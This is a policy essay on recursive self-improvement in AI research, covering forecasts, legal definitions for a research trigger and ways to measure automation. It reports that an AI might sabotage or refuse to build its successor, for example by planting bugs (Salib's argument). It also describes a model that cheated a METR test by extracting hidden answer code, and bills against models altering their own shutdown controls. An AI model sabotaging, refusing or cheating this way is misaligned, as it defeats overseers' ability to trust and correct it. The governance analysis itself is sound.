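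The gaps in AI's abilities that are hardest to close quickly are those that require data from the physical world or from people. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that proving a new drug works can take months or years in a laboratory, so AI would probably reach milestones in biology and chemistry later. Running many copies of an AI helps only partly. A thousand copies in a thousand offices would gain a thousand years of experience in one year, but they would still have to wait a year to see how a year-long project turned out.

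This last group is smaller than it looks, because a breadth test compares AI with people, who face the same delays. Nobody knows what a new drug will do over 30 years, so an AI that doesn't know either is no worse than people on that question. A slow gap counts only where people already have something the system lacks. For example, a nurse may sense which patients are getting worse after seeing thousands of cases that nobody wrote down.

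Even there, nurses acquire that sense within a working life. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need no more experience than they do, and its copies could pool their experience. Kokotajlo expects AI to reach that point, and Tom Davidson argues in the Forethought episode that data bottlenecks will not stop a software explosion. If they are right, many gaps that look slow to close exist because current learning methods are inefficient, and automated researchers could close them once they found a better method.

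Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs. Patel has called it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

### From verifiable tasks to the rest

Much of the recent progress behind the fast forecasts has been on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. Patel explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI's progress on such tasks was a large part of the reason for expecting it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. That inference holds only if skill at verifiable tasks carries over to the whole of AI research, and skill at AI research carries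 over to every other field.

Developers have made models better at mathematics and code through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The method depends on having answers that a program can check. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that improvement at these tasks gives no reason to expect improvement at the other skills a system would need to develop its own successor, such as noticing that a line of research has failed. Copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas because they had the same training.

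The best direct test comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). By Salvaggio's account, the experimenters took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents the questions without the papers, let them design and run their own experiments, and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They did not respond properly to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

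Agents that choose their own questions have done somewhat better, but against a lower standard. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent given written instructions produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked whether the AI reviewers' ratings matched human decisions, so the papers' quality is uncertain.

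These results fit what researchers expected a year earlier. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas. Another pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their training data.

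On the other side, Anthropic's models have become better at suggesting a next step when a researcher has gone wrong, and models are changing fast enough that a failure in July may be a poor guide to the following year. Salvaggio anticipates this defence and thinks it tempts people who want to believe that self-improvement is near. But testing present systems can't refute a forecast about future ones, and the July experiment is more useful as a baseline for comparison with later models.

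There is much less evidence for the step from AI research to everything else. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked AI forecasters and superforecasters about extreme events that might follow a threefold acceleration of AI progress, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling of world energy use within a year. The two groups disagreed sharply. With no acceleration assumed, the AI forecasters' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

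Their explanations suggest why. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected technical obstacles, physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. With only 18 participants, the study is weak evidence about who is right, but it shows that people can agree on how fast AI research will go and still expect very different outcomes in the rest of the world.

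Good evidence of transfer would come from tasks that developers had not trained on and that no program can grade. A researcher at a large technology company, interviewed by Field and colleagues, proposed measuring how well models evaluate research ideas in fields whose papers they had not seen. If those scores rose as models improved at coding, the gains would be spreading. A similar test could cover office management or nursing. A startup founder in the same study suggested watching "model spikiness", the unevenness of a model's abilities. The founder argued that models could improve themselves only when they were competent in every respect that mattered, and would otherwise get stuck on their weaknesses. If that is right, the gaps would have to shrink before runaway AI research could begin, and a research trigger would give little more warning than a breadth test.

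### Whether an AI would build its successor

Salib (2024) raises a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubting that AI would improve itself even if it could. The standard argument about the danger of AI is that people have reason to fear a system far more capable than they are, because its goals may conflict with theirs and it would be better at achieving them. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor is in the same position. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that systems act as if they had goals to protect.

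Salib argues that an AI may not avoid the problem by giving its successor the same objective. In Salib's example, developers reward a system for making paper clips. During training it happens to earn that reward by bending metal, so it comes to value bending. It then trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The two systems now compete for metal despite having the same programmed objective. Exact copies would not be safe either if each valued only the metal it bent itself.

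What happens then depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: seeing this danger, improving AI, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee a more capable system's goals. A system of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger and hold back from improving AI, so progress would level off for a time. Such systems might even sabotage people's attempts to build more capable ones, for example by adding bugs to the code.

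The main reply is that developers can assign AI research to a system without waiting for it to decide to improve itself. Salib concedes most of this. He accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, including by running millions of coordinated copies of a human-level system, and that they could use narrow tools with no awareness of having goals. Salib calls such tools a serious danger but does not count their work as self-improvement. A research trigger is mainly meant to cover these cases.

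The objection would slow a company down only if its AI systems refused the work or deliberately did it badly. The company would soon notice open refusal and would have a strong incentive to train it away. Hidden sabotage would be harder to detect and could delay the research considerably, but an AI that secretly undermined its developer's research would be a strong reason to stop. Progress has not levelled off so far, even as Claude has taken over more of Anthropic's research. Salib could answer that the prediction assumes, roughly, a system that matches an average person at every cognitive task, and that no such system exists yet.

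### What Google DeepMind reported

If AI is already doing much of the work of AI research, progress ought to be getting faster. Sceptics such as Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), have questioned whether it is. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in October, gives them some support. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was taking over some components of the research while people remained involved.

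The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. The News International uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Conditions may also have changed between the report and the interview. But it is convenient for a company to find no acceleration in a safety report and to describe self-improvement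 when promoting its product releases, so neither statement should carry much weight without the underlying data.

The October finding shows that a company can automate parts of its research with little effect on its overall pace, as Amdahl's law would predict. But METR found a clear speed-up at Anthropic. The difference might come from how the two companies use AI or from how each evaluator measured progress. By late 2026, the observed effect of automation on the pace of research ranged from nothing noticeable to about a doubling.

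### How AI researchers divide

People who build AI disagree about the next stage, and their views depend partly on where they work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

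Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while those who had left the companies had mixed views. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could overcome. One doctoral student thought that current language models could not produce an idea that changed the direction of the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to AI automating a doctoral student's work by searching through the many design choices that affect a model.

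The participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers had seen the progress firsthand, and one recalled hearing arguments about AI's limits that "just turned out to be false" within a few years. Their employers also encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. One participant said that an academic who raised self-improvement risked being taken for a crackpot. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

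These explanations make the division hard to use as evidence. Company researchers know more about what the newest systems can do, which is a reason to give their views extra weight, but they also have more to gain from optimism. The interviews took place before the 2026 results, so they can't show how either group has responded to those results.

The participants were also divided about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One forecasting researcher thought that the more concretely someone defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger of an intelligence explosion. A researcher at a leading company thought that automating research with AI might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have needlessly blocked useful progress. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory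 reporting, to fixed limits.

### How much shorter the wait becomes

How much AI shortens the time to general superiority depends on how much it speeds up research and how much of that time is spent waiting for outcomes that nobody can hurry. Suppose that people working without AI would need ten years to close a leading system's remaining gaps, including two years of such waiting. If AI doubled the pace of the other eight years' work, the total would fall to six years. If AI sped up that work 25 times, the figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for a superhuman AI researcher, the eight years would shrink to about four months and the total would be about two years and four months. No speedup could bring the total below the two years of waiting.

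The wait for general superiority can fall to months only if research becomes many times faster and almost every remaining gap can be closed by better methods or more efficient software, with little waiting for the outside world. For research to speed up that much, labour must largely make up for the shortage of experiment compute. Both conditions are possible, but the estimates of σ point in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that gains in AI research spread to unrelated work.

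Automating AI research would probably shorten the time to general superiority, perhaps by several years if that time would otherwise have been long. The twofold speed-up at Anthropic supports this, although Google DeepMind's experience shows that even a modest gain is not guaranteed. There is also a serious possibility that the wait would shrink to months. Informed people put the odds of this within three years at anywhere from about one in ten to better than even. A lawmaker can therefore defend a research trigger as a precaution against a fast transition, but not on the ground that such a transition is certain.

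## Writing automated research into a legal definition

A lawmaker who wants a research trigger as a precaution has to say in a statute what counts as automating AI research. Company policies and bills have used five kinds of definition, which turn on:

- whether AI could replace a stated kind of worker
- how much of the research AI does
- whether the research still involves people
- how much more research each person gets done
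- how fast AI itself is improving

They can lead to different conclusions about the same laboratory. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments. Anthropic reported a similar share of code in May 2026, and *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) relayed an OpenAI employee's account of AI systems running experiments "as directed by humans". A definition that covers this laboratory would probably trigger a ban immediately, so a drafter who wants some warning but not an immediate halt needs a definition that narrowly excludes it.

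### Replacing a stated kind of worker

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In March 2025, the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels. Anthropic summarised the lower one as the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work" and the higher one as a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. By July 2026, it had replaced the entry-level test. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company crosses the threshold if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of 5. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly tests whether AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at comparable cost. "Any team"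 could mean one team or all of them, so legislators would have to specify which they meant if they used this wording in a statute.

The example laboratory is close to meeting the entry-level test. A junior researcher mostly writes code and runs experiments that someone else chose, so the result depends on whether AI could also write the remaining 20 per cent of the code. The laboratory is far from meeting the test for the whole staff unless its AI could also choose the experiments.

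These wordings cover what AI could do, so a company can't avoid them by leaving a capable system unused. Their main weakness is the word "fully". If AI did 95 per cent of the research and people did the rest, each person could get up to 20 times as much done, but the company still wouldn't meet the definition.

The job of an entry-level researcher also changes over time. Once AI writes most of the code, the researcher supervises AI agents, and a system that could do the 2024 version of the job might be unable to do the 2026 version. A statute can deal with this by listing the duties of the job in a fixed year. Under the cost condition, if a researcher costs $1 million a year, AI that does the same work for $5 million counts, but AI that does it for $6 million does not. The statute also needs to define cost carefully, because a company could appear to exceed the limit by using the public price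 of its own model instead of what the model costs to run.

People can disagree about whether a model meets even a fairly concrete job description. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### The share of research that AI does

Measuring the share of research done by AI looks more objective. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan, would add a disclosure requirement to new voluntary agreements under which the US standards agency NIST evaluates leading models before release. Developers would have to disclose, on request, how far they had used AI to "facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model, which could include an estimate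 of how much AI did "without human review". *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Whitesides's office, gives much the same reason for watching this capability as supporters of a research trigger do. But the bill only collects information and, according to Harrigan's office, creates "no new regulatory mandates". It can therefore use a word as broad as "facilitate", which covers any coding assistant, without defining how much automation is too much.

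A trigger would need a numerical threshold, and AI writing 80 per cent of the code is not the same as AI doing 80 per cent of the research. The table shows what the 80 per cent figure implies for the example laboratory if coding takes up 40, 70 or 90 per cent of the research staff's working time. It assumes that AI-written code takes no human time to specify or check and that, as in the earlier example of Amdahl's law, projects spent half their time waiting for experiments before AI wrote the code.

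| Coding as a share of staff time | AI's share of the work | Labour uplift | Resulting speed-up of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 56% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 72% | 3.6 | 1.6 |

A trigger set at half of all research work would therefore cover the laboratory in two of the three cases. Real figures differ just as much. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) compares the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes with the share of its research and development that AI leads, which is 26 per cent.

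Counting tasks instead of hours makes AI's share of the work easy to manipulate. If AI completes 80 of a laboratory's 100 tasks, its share is 80 per cent. If managers then divide each of the 20 human tasks into five smaller ones, AI's share falls to 80 out of 180, or 44 per cent, though the work is the same.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Chips are easier to count than tasks, but someone still has to classify what the chips are used for. When the example laboratory tests an idea that a person chose, using code that AI wrote, the experiment might count as self-improvement or as ordinary research. That classification determines whether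 nearly all of the laboratory's experiment compute falls under the cap or almost none does.

### The absence of human involvement

Many definitions of recursive self-improvement require that AI work without human involvement. Scribner defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Ginns and colleagues describe a system that "proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes" to itself or its successor without human involvement. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which "no human intervention is needed".

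The example laboratory falls outside all three definitions because people direct its research. But suppose a company has automated everything and keeps one person in the process for show. Ginns and colleagues' definition would not cover that company, because a person is still involved, while the AI Security Institute's would, because the person isn't needed. "Needed" is therefore the safer word for a statute, although a regulator would have to establish what would have happened without the person.

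The clearest proposal for a ban comes from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, who announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, it would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. It would also ban models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The second ban could be easier to enforce, because investigators can look for an unauthorised change to a shutdown control without settling how much research AI does. The first needs a definition of recursive self-improvement. It would cover the models that the example laboratory uses now under the loosest use of the term, but not under the AI Security Institute's.

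Such definitions also take effect late. A company could raise its researchers' output twentyfold before people became unnecessary, and by then the trigger would have lost much of its value as an early warning.

### Labour uplift

A definition based on labour uplift covers a laboratory where people remain in charge but get far more done with AI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a threshold of this kind. A model met it if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

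If such an assistant gets as much done as the researcher alone, the threshold is an uplift of 2. The example laboratory is then below the threshold if coding used to take 40 per cent of staff time and above it if coding took 70 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to know how researchers spent their time before AI arrived. Many companies may never have recorded this, and a researcher hired in 2026 has no 2024 baseline.

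The company also controls most of the evidence. If the law relied on staff surveys, managers who wanted a low uplift figure could ask about "useful" output and let staff discount code that was unlikely to matter. Uplift can also overstate progress. If a laboratory is short of chips, a productivity gain with little effect on capabilities might trigger a ban.

### A progress multiplier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, defined its threshold as a model that "could compress" two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noted that this might mean doubling either the pace at which capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant the pace of capability improvement, which the table suggests is much harder to double than productivity.

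Version 3.4 is more exact. A company can cross the threshold either by replacing its research staff or through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate capabilities at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, measured against both the rate it would have expected and the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models. Automation of research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

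"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The attribution condition is there because a company could reach 81-fold by buying chips. If it raised compute 27-fold while efficiency only tripled, the total would be 27 × 3 = 81, with no contribution from automated research. The total would also be 81 if efficiency rose 27-fold and compute only tripled, but automation would then be the likely cause. If both rose 9-fold, half of the acceleration would come from chips, and lawyers could argue about whether the other half was "substantial". The word "plausible" helps the regulator, because a company can't escape merely by showing that hiring or new chips might also explain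 the change.

The example laboratory is clearly outside this definition unless something besides AI coding has sped it up. A progress multiplier measures what lawmakers fear, and a company can't change it by rearranging job titles or task lists. But a company that automates parts of its research without a noticeable speed-up, as Google DeepMind does, can fall outside the definition.

The trigger can also come late. A company that compares one year's progress with the last discovers a doubling only after it has made two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic's policy addresses this with the word "expect", which means a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. But the company makes that forecast itself, and one that wanted to avoid the threshold could predict a slowdown. A statute would have to give that judgement to a regulator with access to the same data.

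A law should leave out the attribution condition's requirement that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". With that requirement, a company that doubled its pace could argue that returns to research were falling and that the doubling was a one-off jump. A court would then have to settle the disputed value of r. OpenAI's April 2025 framework avoids this issue but sets a much higher bar. One way to reach its top level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

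### When a person only approves what AI decides

In the example laboratory, people choose the experiments. Suppose that AI agents now propose 400 experiments a day, each with a recommendation, and one researcher approves or rejects them over eight hours, with an average of 72 seconds for each. The company could still say that a person chooses every experiment, and any definition that depended on human involvement would treat the laboratory the same as before.

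In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed, as a red line, that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues cite this proposal and ask what makes approval meaningful. To give "assistance", a person must do more than sign off, but a one-line instruction might be enough.

A minimum time per approval would be simple to check, but a reviewer could easily meet it by leaving a proposal open on a screen. A minimum rate of refusals would encourage the company to pad the list with bad proposals. The regulator could instead slip flawed proposals into the queue without warning and count how many the reviewer stopped, a test that would be harder to fake.

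Another test compares projects done with and without the human reviewer. If the results are equally good, the research no longer needs the reviewer's approval, and the law can treat it as automated. But the test measures only the quality of the research. A reviewer who adds nothing to 999 projects and stops one dangerous project would look useless in a small sample, so a company should not take the result as a reason to drop review.

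### A model, a system of agents or a company

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Drafters of a law face a practical version of that question, because they have to specify what must have the capability. Khanna's proposal refers to models. Anthropic's threshold referred to "a model" in version 3.0 and "our models" in version 3.4. This small change matters a good deal because models that can't do AI research alone might replace the staff together, for example if one proposes experiments, another writes the code and a third reads the results.

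Treating the whole system of agents as the unit solves that problem but creates another, because engineers can rearrange a system in an afternoon by giving the agents new tools or instructions. If the law covered only the arrangement inspectors had tested, a company could switch to a different one the next day. The law should therefore cover any arrangement the company could readily put together from what it has.

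A company is a more stable unit, and a court can give it orders. But a company might move its automated research to a subsidiary or contractor, or do it with a rented model whose developer might do no automated research itself. A workable law would be based on the capability of all the AI systems a company can use, and would place the duties on the company and anyone who does research on its behalf.

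A second California bill of 7 December, AB 1, treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and sets its model size threshold at 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such a threshold exempts small developers, but if it applied to each model separately, it might miss a group of small models that did research well together.

### "Substantially" and ordinary coding tools

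A drafter who thinks a law using "fully" would apply too late will probably try "substantially". A law that applies once AI "substantially automates" AI research could easily cover the example laboratory, since 80 per cent of the code is substantial. It might also cover a company whose engineers use only a good coding assistant.

Looser wordings are worse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Californian congressman Brad Sherman offered in June 2026, would extend a statutory term to AI that "may possess" certain properties. One of these is "ambition", and its indicators include "recursively self-improving AI". It would be hard to prove that an advanced system could not qualify.

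The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that works on security policy, has tried to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 it published comments on a policy framework that treats any case where "AI development is itself accelerated by AI" as an early sign of recursive self-improvement (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The institute called this idea the framework's "spine". Under such a definition, a tool that saves an engineer an hour would count as an early sign.

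The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is narrower. An AI system must be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", and the improved version must then make further improvements. This excludes a tool that only tidies up a company's website, however much code it writes, and a single improvement that leads to no others.

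The example laboratory remains a hard case. Its AI writes the code that trains the next model, which then writes more of the code, so in a sense recursive self-improvement has already begun. But people still direct the process, and the definition sets no minimum share of the work that the AI must do. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually, through better models, tools and ways of connecting agents, and says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. This focus fits because the same model can be a coding tool in one configuration and a researcher in another.

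A drafter could distinguish research agents from coding tools by who acts on the result when an experiment ends. A research agent reads the result and starts the next experiment itself, whereas with a coding tool a person reads the result and asks for the next change, so the work stops when that person leaves. By this test, the example laboratory is using a coding tool, even though AI writes most of its code. An agent might run a few follow-up tests without doing much research, so the law would also need to say how long the AI must be able to continue usefully, perhaps through a project that would take a team of people a month.

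### A model clause

The following clause combines a replacement test with a progress multiplier, so that a company caught by either one is covered:

1. A developer crosses the research threshold when the regulator finds that (a) or (b) is true.
   - (a) The AI systems available to the developer, in any arrangement it could readily make, could take at least half of the reference projects from a stated goal to a sound conclusion. They could do so without any decision by a person that materially improves the result, and at no more than five times the cost of employing people.
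   - (b) The developer's AI capabilities are improving at least twice as fast as in the reference period, or the regulator reasonably expects them to do so within 12 months. Automated AI research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.
2. The reference projects represent the work of AI research scientists and engineers in 2025. Each would take a team of people at least a month. The regulator chooses the projects and keeps them secret.
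3. A person's approval counts as a decision only if that person has the time, information and authority to refuse, and the regulator's tests show that the person refuses flawed proposals.
4. "Developer" includes affiliates, contractors and anyone else who does research on the developer's behalf. "AI systems" includes systems that others built.

On the figures in the table, the example laboratory does not meet (b). It also does not meet (a) if its AI cannot choose experiments well. If the AI could choose them well and people still chose them only out of habit, the laboratory would meet (a) without changing how it works. The definition covers this case deliberately, because otherwise a company could become able to automate its research and wait for a convenient moment to begin.

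The reference projects are the weakest part of (a). Published work from 2025 may be in the models' training data, so the regulator would need unpublished projects, and the companies hold most of those. The projects will also become less typical of AI research every year. Few have a single correct answer, so experts would have to judge whether a conclusion was sound. The "at least half" threshold is a choice about how much risk to accept, and no evidence shows that danger begins there. A company could also make its systems look weaker by testing them with poor tools or too little computing power, unless the regulator ran the tests itself.

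Part (b) gives the regulator a lot of discretion. A company facing a ban would challenge the finding that an acceleration was "reasonably expected", and a year in court could outlast the transition the law was meant to catch. Lawmakers could keep the restrictions in force during an appeal, but that would halt some companies by mistake. New developers would have no reference period of their own, so they would have to use an industry average.

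The clause could also miss a system that was poor at most research but good at one kind that improved the system itself, such as generating its own training data. That system might complete only a tenth of the reference projects and still improve very quickly. Part (a) would not apply to it, and part (b) would apply only once the regulator had seen the acceleration or correctly predicted it.

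## Measuring how far AI research has been automated

A regulator applying a clause like this one would have to measure how much research a company's AI can do unaided and how fast that AI is improving. Six instruments are relevant: task tests, controlled trials, staff surveys, counts of output, the share of work that AI leads, and capability indices. Their results differ enough that a company could pick whichever suited it, so a statute should specify which instruments to use and how to combine them.

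### Task tests and time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known task test. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software and research tasks, then gives AI agents the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

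Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the agent's horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of success when t equals h. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person three hours or less.

A test saturates when the best systems solve nearly everything in it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the longest tasks METR was using in early 2026 took people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on h. Its estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

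Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would give up a month to do one. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human completion times for long tasks were already more often guessed than measured.

METR released a harder set of tests on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

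Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months, whereas Lee put it at six or seven. The figures probably differ because they cover different years. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, while doubling every six and a half months multiplies it by only 3.6.

For any given set of years, though, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from 5 to 28 hours. A law that set its threshold at a 40-hour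 horizon would therefore depend on the level, which is the less reliable measure.

Agents can also cheat. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

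Test tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal figures with METR's measure, as projected from benchmark scores. The projection gave the leading model a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September at an 80 per cent success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The gap is partly because the leading model was not necessarily one that either company was using. When Naam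 compared like with like, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Critics of Naam's comparison objected that some of the researchers' requests may be impossible. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. This could make the internal horizons look much too short. Even so, a regulator who relied on benchmark tasks alone would probably overestimate what the same system could do in a laboratory.

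### Tests of judgement

METR's November update also tested skills that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Yet the same report says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A regulator who recorded only whether each design was useful would have seen no change over that year. A graded scale shows the improvement and gives some warning before the first useful design.

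The result fits the evidence that AI agents are better at the engineering in research than at choosing its direction, but it comes from one organisation's staff judging proposals for their own work. Researchers at another laboratory might apply a different standard, or disagree with each other. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and thought much more work was needed.

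These tests are slow to run because experts have to read every design. If three experts each spent two hours on each of 50 designs, grading would take 300 hours. A regulator could do that once or twice a year for each leading company, but not for every new version of a model.

### Controlled trials

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people with their own work. In early 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their planned tasks they could use AI on. The developers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

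That result is now out of date. METR's follow-up study suggested that newer models do speed developers up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the study design no longer gives a reliable figure. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes five of them 5 times as fast and the other five 1.2 times as fast, so all ten take about 5.2 hours and the true speed-up is about 1.9. If the developer withholds the first five, the study finds a speed-up of only 1.2.

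Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. If a developer supervises four agents, and each takes two hours on a task that would take one hour by hand, the developer finishes four tasks in two hours. That is twice the old rate, even though each task, timed on its own, takes twice as long.

Both problems make AI look less helpful than it is, and METR said that the true acceleration was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Such a trial can still give a regulator a lower bound on the acceleration, but it is weaker evidence about research, because the developers did software tasks with models that were already public.

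### Staff surveys

Surveys are quick and can cover the parts of research that rely on judgement, but the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated their own uplift at a median of 4. By November, informal self-reports from its staff were about 12 (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The two figures may not be comparable, because people who volunteer an estimate may be the keenest users.

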